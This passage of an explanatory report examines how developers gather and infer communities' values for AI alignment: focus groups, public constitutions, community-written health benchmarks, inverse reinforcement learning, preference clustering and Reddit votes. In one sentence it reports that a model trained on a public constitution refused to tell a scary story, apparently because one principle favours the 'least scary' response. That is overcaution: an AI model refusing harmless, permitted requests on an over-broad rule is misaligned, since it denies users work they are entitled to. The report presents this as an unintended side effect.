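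Ordinary members can also give a misleading picture if researchers ask too few of them. In the health example, 27 of the 30 people in the minority expect one another to include the family, and three do not. If researchers invite 11 of the 30 at random, there is about a 24% chance that they will invite none of the three. They could then report a unanimous norm even though no one misled them.

### Choosing what people respond to

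Bergman and colleagues wanted participants to react to conversations rather than to abstract principles. They asked four specialists in online abuse, one for each group, to list themes such as the stereotype that Latino people are in the country illegally. A language model then generated both sides of hundreds of dialogues on each theme between a hostile user and a chatbot. The researchers picked six to ten for each session, leaving out anything plainly harmless or very offensive, because they expected borderline cases to start more discussion.

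This gave people something definite to talk about but also limited what they could say. The researchers partly corrected for this by asking each group in its first session which themes were missing, and using the answers to prepare the second. For a health assistant, the choice of examples could decide the outcome. If the 30 see only conversations between the assistant and a patient who is alone, they can comment on the assistant's tone and accuracy but have little reason to mention that the patient's daughter should have been there.

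Examples also influence people's answers. When the Samiksha team gave its participants a sample question about snakebites, several wrote questions about rat bites. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and based seven of them on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They think these had little effect on the outcome, because most participants would have seen more statements from other members of the public.

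Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, tried to do without such examples. They asked two small groups, students at MIT and professionals from India, to talk freely with a chatbot that taught history and label any values they noticed in its answers. The training used examples from an unrelated subject. The Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir, while the students asked about the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X. But people found the task strange. Until the researchers improved the training, participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe parts of a text rather than values.

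### Running the discussion

Before their session, STELA's participants spent about half an hour rating the dialogues on a seven-point scale and giving reasons. They then met by video in groups of four to six for 90 minutes, with a professional moderator who asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing a dialogue, they rated it again without seeing one another's scores. Each of the four communities had two sessions.

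In conversation, participants gave reasons that a score would not have captured. In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the engineer is no longer underprivileged. One participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from going to university at all. Another said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge the case and referred the engineer to someone who could. The two objections suggest different rules for the chatbot.

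Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They could not reply to one another, so nobody could ask what a statement meant or change someone's mind by explaining it. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced a more considered result.

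However, Soni and colleagues warn that a discussion group can reproduce the power relations of the society around it, and they recommend smaller sessions for people whom others might talk over. A young woman in the minority community may privately prefer (b), the offer to include family, but not speak against (c), patient and family together, in front of her husband's aunt. Private ratings before and after the session, like STELA's, would give her a way to disagree.

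### Turning talk into rules

Two STELA authors took notes in the sessions and drafted rules from what participants criticised or suggested. One participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. The two kept a rule even if only one of them had spotted it. They then merged similar rules from different groups, leaving 38.

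Participants did not have to agree, so a rule could begin with one person's remark. The 38 rules therefore list concerns raised in the groups. They don't establish a majority preference, let alone a joint commitment or a group ruling in the senses described earlier.

Merging also changed the rules. Latina/o/x participants, women and Southeast Asian participants had all objected to chatbots that guess what a user wants. The combined rule forbids assumptions about a user's identity, preferences or intentions "unless explicitly stated". In the health example, that wording would count against (c), because (c) includes relatives unless the patient objects. The rule would then be used to judge the role of families in medicine, although the participants' objection was not about that.

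A shared label can also hide a disagreement. Both groups that Soni and colleagues studied complained of "bias", but the Indian professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race, slavery and the treatment of Indigenous people. An algorithm that grouped the labels by wording would have shown a consensus. Soni and colleagues recommend that participants define their own labels and attach examples to them.

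Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls the general problem ontological flattening, in which developers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, treat the category as neutral, and give the people concerned no way to challenge it. One of his cases is a project he worked on that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants from 30 community organisations began with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on each criterion, and the majority judgments became training data. The trained model did better than the original in later comparisons, but many of these were neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer may mean that the images are equally good, that the picture leaves out what matters, or that the answer depends on who is using the space. Training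 on winners and losers discards these distinctions.

In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers removed duplicate, irrelevant and unusable statements, which left 275. They ranked these by a score that rewards support in every opinion group, and kept the highest-ranked until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's constitution, because they worried that a different number might disrupt training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles.

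Some of the principles are too vague to guide training. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) object that such principles shift the power to set norms from the public to the grader, the model that compares answers during training. To pick the most acceptable way to deliver a diagnosis, a grader must first choose whether to consider the 70 or the 30, and the principle gives no basis for that choice.

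The selection also removed the two statements that bear most directly on communitarian values. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. The final list includes a principle about helping communities flourish and another about respecting human autonomy, but nothing about what to do when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

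### How the rules differed from the developers' own

Bergman and colleagues sorted their rules into ten categories and did the same with three developers' rule sets: Anthropic's for Claude, DeepMind's for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, and Meta's for Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set's rules in eight of those categories. Some rules counted in more than one category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
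|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Considerate | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Developers were mostly concerned with preventing harm. Participants more often wanted the chatbot to admit uncertainty and give balanced answers with sources and context. For example, an African American participant called an answer about unequal access to computers only "partly correct" because it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

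The method probably explains part of this contrast. The researchers had removed the worst abuse from the borderline replies that participants discussed, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against it. The lack of rules about human rights doesn't show that participants cared little about those rights, since the sessions covered particular replies rather than everything a chatbot might do.

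STELA also had no comparison group from outside its four communities. Collective Constitutional AI partly fills that gap. Its public constitution, based on online votes from a national sample, shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity, presenting all sides, and accessibility for people with disabilities. STELA's focus groups asked for much the same impartiality, so the main contrast in STELA may be between users and developers, and have little to do with membership of a marginalised community.

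The rules that only one group produced are better evidence of knowledge particular to that group. Latina/o/x participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". African American participants objected to inferring race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants objected to disparaging descriptions of a people's customs. The groups also differed in emphasis. Consideration for the user accounted for 4 of the 21 classifications in the women's rules and none of the 21 in the Latina/o/x rules, but these numbers are so small that one more session could have changed the difference.

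### What changed in the trained model

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on their rules, and they leave open whether community rules prevent harm better than developers' rules do. Huang and colleagues trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by Anthropic. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution was slightly more harmless, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

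The clearest measured difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. Its answers to some sample prompts also matched its principles. It explained why the moon landings were real, whereas the other model declined to take a view. It also refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one of the 75 principles favours the "least scary" response, though the people who voted for that principle probably didn't intend to rule out scary stories.

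On a survey of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People can want an AI system to respond differently from how they would in its place, so a developer who copied a community's survey answers into a model might violate the community's own rules for how the model should behave.

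None of these tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. For example, a rule about including relatives in a serious diagnosis would have little effect if no training prompts involved illness.

### Letting community members set the test

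A community can also influence an AI system by deciding how to judge it. In Samiksha, researchers from Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up health topics with advice from the five organisations. They then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions that they might ask a doctor or nurse. In one, a new mother's older relatives tell her to breastfeed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. In another, a woman had a caesarean six years ago and her family thinks it is time for a second child.

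Speakers of the three languages, including 12 of the original 15, then judged answers from three language models. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared pairs of answers by personal preference and recorded a spoken explanation.

The organisations wanted answers to take account of a user's family and social situation and to avoid "narrowly individualistic framings", which these ratings do not directly cover. Hamna and colleagues condensed the advice into the four criteria partly because the test used single exchanges and non-expert judges. An answer that tells the new mother to ignore her relatives could score full marks on all four. The pairwise comparisons and recordings might show that someone disliked it, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would not find out.

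The people who wrote the questions also differed from many of the people the organisations serve. They were aged 19 to 36, 14 of the 15 had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. Elderly villagers might have asked different questions and wanted different answers.

The researchers also could not rely on AI to judge the answers. When two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, scored the same answers, their scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (about 0.13) and more strongly with each other (about 0.40). The models gave nearly every answer a high score and missed gaps and errors that people noticed. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need new human ratings to find out.

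### Returning the rules for approval

STELA's participants did not approve the final rules. Four outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to what participants had said. A separate review for legal and human rights problems found some tensions, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect participants' views. Bergman and colleagues say the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. In Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on the original statements, but the organisers then merged and reworded them and did not put the resulting 75 principles to another vote.

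Konya and colleagues did include a final vote when they developed rules for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health. About 300 Americans discussed what the chatbot should achieve, a language model drafted objectives from their statements, and seven mental health experts refined the drafts. A second group of about 300 then voted. The researchers kept only objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic segment. Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final sets of objectives. The experts then wrote detailed rules for meeting them.

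This arrangement makes sense when people agree on the goal and need expertise to reach it, but it works less well when they disagree about the rules themselves. All 100 people in the health example might approve the objective that patients should feel supported, and leave experts to choose between speaking to the patient alone and bringing in the family. Their agreement would then hide the one question on which the two communities differ. The developer would need to ask both communities about the rule itself, with examples of what the assistant would say.

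A vote also matters only if it can change the outcome. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, in which people can speak, from arrangements that let them make certain decisions, stop a release, or appeal to a named person who must respond. If the minority's health council rejects the draft policy and the developer can still release the assistant without giving a reason, the council has only been consulted.

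If a community is given more power, its members may approve a rule that violates someone's rights. Bergman and colleagues think deferring to experts may sometimes be necessary to correct this. For Samiksha, the researchers plan to invite the organisations to review topics, questions and scoring criteria in later rounds, and to pay them, which they did not do in 2025. The organisations could then notice that family context had disappeared from the criteria, but it is unclear from the plan whether they could insist on putting it back.

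## Inferring a community's values from what its members do

Asking people what they value is slow, and their answers depend on who asks, which examples the researchers show and who else is in the room. Some researchers therefore try to infer a group's values from its members' behaviour. They have used moves in a video game, choices between train routes, and votes on the discussion site Reddit. Data on behaviour is often easy to collect, and it can reveal things people would not think to mention. But these researchers all assume that what members of a group usually do shows what the group values, and that assumption is much less well supported than the mathematics they use with it.

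### Learning a reward from a cooking game

Children pick up many of their culture's norms by watching other people, and Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Culturally-attuned AI* that an AI system could do the same. They tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work in adjoining kitchens. A cook earns 10 points for fetching three onions, putting them in a pot and delivering the soup in a bowl. The cook on the right has a much longer walk to the onions than the cook on the left. The left cook can help by leaving an onion on a shared counter, but this takes time, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

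The researchers recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected them to share more. Everyone played the first round on the left. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program, which signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

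The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward from each group's first-round play. They used 2,958 short sequences from both groups, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. Eighteen numbers described the situation at each moment, including the player's position, whether an onion was on the shared counter, and whether the other cook was holding one.

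The algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward for these features and trains an agent to maximise it. It then compares how often the agent gets into each situation with how often the human players did. If the agent leaves onions on the counter less often than people did, the algorithm raises the reward for doing so and trains the agent again. After many repetitions, the agent's behaviour resembles the group's, and the algorithm outputs a reward function that assigns a number to any situation in the game.

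Researchers can inspect the learned reward values. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

The learned rewards also carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of these layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more strongly in all six. A count of shared onions depends on both a player's willingness to help and the length of the walk. A reward function can separate the two if the researchers know the layout.

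Oliveira and colleagues also tried the rewards in a different task, in which an agent with a regular income repeatedly decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent with the reward from Latino participants donated more often. The researchers had linked the two tasks by hand, treating onions and money as examples of the same kind of resource. The agent did not learn that sharing food and giving money express the same value, and for people they may not. No people played the donation game, so the researchers could not check whether the two groups would differ in it. They mention an earlier experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

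### How much a group average says about its members

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing. The journal article omits this figure, but the test statistic it reports implies that which of the two groups a participant belonged to explains about 4% on its own.

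The difference between the groups could still be real. One minute of play is a noisy measure of a person's generosity, so no set of background facts could explain most of the variation. A gap of this size would also rarely arise by chance among 300 people. But the 8% limits what a developer can do with the result. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average (0.28 against 0.24 in one, 0.21 against 0.14 in the other), which suggests that many players shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. An agent that reproduces the average may behave like hardly anyone in the group. The agent would also learn very little about a user's generosity from knowing that the user is Latino.

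Gender also complicates the comparison. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues report that the cultural difference remained significant when they controlled for gender, age and politics. But they sorted the two agents' training sequences by cultural group alone, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 probably includes some of the difference between men and women.

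The later rounds of the game suggest that the reward also left out part of the players' values. In round two, participants moved to the disadvantaged kitchen on the right, and the program on the left shared its onions with a randomly chosen half of them. When participants returned to the left for round three, those who had received onions shared significantly more than they had in round one, while the rest hardly changed. By then, the difference between White and Latino participants was no longer statistically significant.

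One explanation is that people think they should pass on help they have received. The agents could not have learned such a rule, because their training data came only from round one and the 18 features describe only the current state of the kitchen.

### Sorting people by the values behind their choices

Oliveira and colleagues chose the groups of people in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to form the groups instead. They think a society usually contains several value systems, which a single average would misrepresent.

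They describe a society in two layers. The first is a grounding, which specifies what each value means in practice by scoring every option on every value. They assume the whole society shares it. The second is a small number of value systems, each a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each value counts. The algorithm assigns every person to one value system, and people who share a value system form a cluster.

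In the health example, suppose the relevant values are privacy and family involvement, and everyone agrees on the scores in the first two columns below. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results for each policy gives totals that can be used to rank the policies.

| Policy | Privacy | Family involvement | Total if privacy has weight 0.8 | Total if privacy has weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
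| (a) patient alone | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| (b) patient, with an offer to include family | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| (c) patient and family together | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| (d) family first | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The first set of weights reproduces the 70-person majority's ranking, and the second reproduces the 30-person minority's.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge such a description by three measures. Coherence is how closely the grounding matches people's own judgments about which option better serves each value. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their cluster's weights predict correctly, averaged over everyone. If all 100 people compare every pair of policies, a single cluster with the majority's weights predicts every choice made by the 70 and none made by the 30, so its representativeness is 0.70. With two clusters, it rises to 1.

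Giving each person their own cluster would also achieve perfect representativeness, but it would reveal nothing about groups. The third measure, conciseness, discourages this by measuring the share of choices on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The two clusters in the example disagree about every pair, so conciseness is 1. If the algorithm split the 70 into two clusters with the same weights, conciseness would fall to 0.

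To find a good description, the algorithm assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices, adjusts the model to fit each cluster's members better, and repeats both steps. It occasionally adds or removes a cluster at random to avoid settling on a poor solution. It prioritizes coherence, then looks for a good balance between the other two measures.

The algorithm has to learn the grounding and the weights together, because people's judgments about a value rank the options but don't determine their exact scores. With the scores in the table, no set of weights puts (b) first. If (b) scored 2.5 for privacy, the order of the policies on each value would be the same, but someone who gave privacy a weight of 0.6 would prefer (b).

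The researchers tested the method on an existing survey of 388 rail travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller had chosen nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. They assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system predicted 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, and three value systems, one for each cluster of travellers, predicted 84.5%. The largest cluster, with about 262 people, gave nearly all the weight to comfort. About 88 people cared mostly about time, and about 38 cared mostly about cost. The two most similar clusters disagreed on 43% of the choices.

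Coherence was perfect, but the researchers wrote the judgments about each value themselves. They decided, for example, that a route is more comfortable if it has fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. The result therefore shows only that the model learned the researchers' definitions, which travellers may not share. Assuming a shared grounding would be much riskier in the health example. Both communities might give great weight to respect for the patient, while the 70 think that respect requires privacy and the 30 think it is disrespectful to leave a sick person alone with bad news. A method that assumes a shared meaning would treat this as a difference in how much people care about respect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, where the method would be most useful to developers.

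The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters. They tried limits from two to twelve, and the algorithm always used as many clusters as they allowed. Their combined score favoured two clusters, but they preferred three because using two clusters predicted choices hardly better than using one.

The clusters may also not reflect different values at all. In a separate test, the researchers fitted one ordinary reward model to everybody's choices, without clusters or named values, and it reproduced about 96% of those choices. They take this to mean that simple weights sacrifice accuracy for an explanation people can understand. It could also mean that the travellers had similar but more complicated preferences, and looked different because each saw different pairs of routes. Or the model may have memorised some of the choices.

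A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method from single choices to sequences of actions. The algorithm learns a way of behaving for each cluster and requests new comparisons as it trains. It predicted 97% of comparisons in a firefighting simulation, up from 92% with the earlier version, and 91% in a driving simulation, up from 77%.

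The people in these tests were also simulated. They all shared the same grounding, and each had a fixed set of weights, so the tests could not show whether real people fit that description. Even so, the algorithm found only four to six clusters among simulated drivers with 14 different sets of weights. It can evidently merge groups with different values, which is a concern for any small community that resembles a larger one.

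### Treating online votes as a community's preferences

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose users vote comments up or down. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used these votes to train language models for particular communities. They collected questions posted in 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality, and paired the replies to each one. If the later reply in a pair had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one, they counted the later reply as the one the community preferred. Requiring the preferred reply to be the later one corrects for the extra time that early replies have to collect votes.

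This produced more than a million pairs. The researchers put the subreddit's name in front of each question and trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on the pairs. The model could learn, for example, that r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources and that r/History is less strict. The trained model takes a community's name and a question and returns an answer in a style that the community tends to upvote.

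Kumar and colleagues first trained reward models to predict which of two replies had won more votes. Adding the community's name raised their accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, to about 65%. The communities' preferences may still have differed more than this small gain suggests, because the question often reveals where it was posted. They found that the name made less difference to their language model's answers when the community was easy to guess from the question.

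Human raters preferred answers from the model given the community's name 46.5% of the time, and answers from a similar model without it 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. The advantage was largest for r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), which suggests that such training helps most when a community's views differ from those the model usually expresses. But the researchers could not recruit enough community members. About 42% of the raters were new to the subreddit they judged and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. The raters were also guessing which answer would get more upvotes, so their ratings don't show whether members would endorse the answers.

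*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests whether language models can predict a community's preferences without such training. Its 12,149 items come from 6,919 Reddit communities. For each item, a model receives a post, a description of the community based on its most popular posts and comments, and an average of four possible replies. The model has to pick the reply the community liked best.

Lin and Wei had to infer the correct answer because Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. A reply with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 and 95. They estimated each reply's upvotes and downvotes from its score and the proportion of upvotes on the original post. If two thirds of the votes on the post were upvotes, for example, a score of 5 on the reply would imply 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes. They then adjusted the estimates so that those based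 on few votes were more stable, and converted them into shares of the community's support.

The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 40.3% of the time, and the weakest did so just under 30% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. Accuracy was lower in communities with few subscribers, so a developer who relied on a model's general knowledge would get the least reliable answers about the communities with the fewest members to notice a mistake.

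Another part of the test suggests that the models had learned more about what communities discuss than about what they prefer. Lin and Wei showed the models how votes were divided among several replies and asked which community had cast them. Given only the text, without the votes, most models kept at least 85% of their accuracy, so they were mostly recognising communities by their subjects and vocabulary.

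These models, which include GPT-4o and Grok-4, are no longer current, so 40% is not necessarily the limit of what AI can do. *VASTU* (2026), published in the same month as *CommunityBench*, also concluded that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities. By May 2026, *Handle with CARE* (2026) had reported large gains with newer models, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro, in reproducing how 207 subreddits react when researchers told the model about the community. However, that test measured a community's overall attitudes and tone, so its results are not directly comparable with a score for picking the favourite reply. Models will probably keep improving at predicting reactions, but even a perfect prediction of votes would reveal a community's values only if the votes expressed them.

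### Why usual behaviour can differ from endorsed norms

People often act as they do because they have little choice. In the Swiss survey, 23% of travellers in the cluster of people who cared about time were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. Those in the cluster who cared about cost had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car. Someone who takes the slow train because the fast one is too expensive does not necessarily value money above time. The weights may reflect people's budgets, or their employers', as much as their values.

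The same problem could make two different communities look identical. Suppose clinic records show that 40% of patients in both the majority and the minority bring relatives to serious appointments. Under the formula that turns choices into scores, the value of bringing a relative minus its cost is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If bringing a relative costs majority patients nothing, they slightly prefer to come alone. But if relatives in the minority lose a day's pay, equivalent to a cost of 2 on the same scale, minority patients value bringing them at about 1.6. Inverse reinforcement learning could distinguish the two cases if somebody had recorded the cost, just as Oliveira and colleagues knew the distances in their kitchens, but clinic records are unlikely to include relatives' lost wages.

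Upvotes have a different weakness, which is that people upvote comments that are funny or flatter the group as well as comments they think are right. Votes also rank only the replies that somebody posted, just as raters can only choose among the answers in a preference dataset. Kumar and colleagues excluded deleted comments from their data, probably including some that moderators had removed for breaking a rule. This made sense for training a chatbot, but a removal is often better evidence of a norm than the votes on the remaining comments. Lin and Wei acknowledge that votes are only a proxy for collective preferences, and suggest adding moderation records and evidence of whether members follow explicit rules.

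Their suggestion would also be useful outside Reddit. When people hold a commitment jointly, they feel entitled to complain if someone ignores it, so researchers can learn a lot from how people react to a breach. If most patients from the minority come to the clinic alone and their relatives regularly object, the community may have a norm that its members find hard to follow. If nobody minds, coming with family is probably just a habit some of them have. The average over all visits would be the same in both cases.

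The groups in these studies also differ in how far they are communities. A cluster of rail travellers consists of people who make similar choices but need not know one another or expect anything of one another. The same person might belong to the cluster that prioritises time when travelling for business and the one that prioritises cost when going shopping. "White" and "Latino" are demographic categories, like the groups in STELA. A subreddit is closer to being a community, since people choose to take part and it often has its own rules. But Reddit does not publish individual votes, so researchers can't tell whether a popular answer has the support of most members or of a very active few. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community as homogeneous, and that a model trained this way could marginalise members who disagree.

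Even a perfect record of a community's behaviour would include things its members regret. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could learn prejudice and discrimination if these are common in the group it observes, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. The filter would need a standard for what to remove, which cannot come from the group's average behaviour.

A developer could instead ask the people concerned whether the inferred values are right. Learned rewards and weights suit this because they can be short enough to read. In the clinic case, the developer might tell members of the minority that their visits suggest they slightly prefer to see the doctor alone, and ask if that is true. Someone might answer that their family would always come if the clinic opened in the evening. None of these studies included such a check.

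## Individualist defaults in model answers and in vote counting

After recording a community's commitments, by asking its members or by watching them, a developer still has to train a model on the record. Two defaults in that work favour individuals, and correcting one does not correct the other. First, the answers that people compare usually come from language models, which tend to write from a secular and self-expressive point of view, so a rater with other commitments may find no answer that reflects them. Second, the developer counts each choice as one person's, so a community has no vote of its own.

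### The values in models' default answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the answers people want from a chatbot with the answers chatbots write. In each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), the polling company YouGov recruited a sample of 3,000 adults that resembled the national population. Each participant read 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short answers to each.

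Three of the four answers differed in the values they expressed. For 70% of the requests, participants saw one answer from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. The dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The fourth answer was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

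The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries, even though the same two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Knowing that a user is French or Indian would therefore do little to help a developer predict which answer to an everyday request the user prefers.

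Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same requests 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one. In an earlier check, its labels had matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models came out as both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

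The 41% excludes every occasion on which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two answers of that kind and one of the opposite kind. That is a fair reason, but people choosing at random would have picked the default a quarter of the time, so Americans evidently liked something about it, whether its values or its style. When the researchers put these choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in each country stayed on the survival side. The study is good evidence that many people sometimes want answers that models rarely write, but it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike the answers they get.

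### Training when no traditional answer is on offer

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never drafts a religious reply, nobody can choose it, and the data won't show that anybody wanted it. Likewise, if all the health assistant's drafts addressed only the patient, the data would miss what the 30 people in the minority want.

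Drawing several answers independently from the same model doesn't help much. On average, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Reaching 60% would take more than 20 answers per question, far more than a rater could be expected to read. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help either, because varied wording can still express the same values.

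The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although neither appears in the instruction.

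They also tested whether this improves training. They took about 6,000 opening questions from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values, and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent draws from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 different models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o stood in for the raters. In each run it applied one criterion, always choosing the most traditional, most secular, most survival-oriented or most self-expressive answer. They then used four methods to adapt two Llama models to these choices.

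The fine-tuned models barely moved towards the chosen value when the answers were drawn independently, even with answers from 21 models. When the answers were negatively correlated, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. In the run for traditional values, the simulated raters were unanimous, as if the whole population belonged to one traditional community. Such a community would have changed the model very little by winning every vote on independently drawn answers, because those answers were so similar, and no aggregation rule can fix that.

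GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results. This is reasonable for comparing ways of drawing answers, since the same model graded all three sets, but it doesn't show that traditional people would like the new answers. A model's version of a traditional reply could also be a caricature. A developer could reduce that risk by asking community members to write one of the candidates.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's explanation of the choice. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Despite its name, the dataset records what individuals prefer, not what members of a community expect of one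 another.

### How far self-expression stands for individualism

Self-expression and individualism overlap only loosely, as the definitions that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o show. Self-expression covers environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners, equality for women and LGBTQ people, and a say in political and economic decisions. Neighbours who campaign together for cleaner air are expressing these values collectively. Survival values include economic security, which a person can want purely for themselves.

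Duties to one's family, the issue in the health example, mostly belong to the other dimension, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Its definitions link traditional values to ties between parents and children, and secular-rational values to individual autonomy. The models' secular answers are therefore better evidence of an individualist default than their self-expressive ones, but they also reflect attitudes to religion and national pride. Some requests in the study did have answers that contrasted individualism with collectivism, but the 41% excludes them. Together with requests about gender roles, they made up the remaining 30% of the pool.

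### Advice about family and work from newer models

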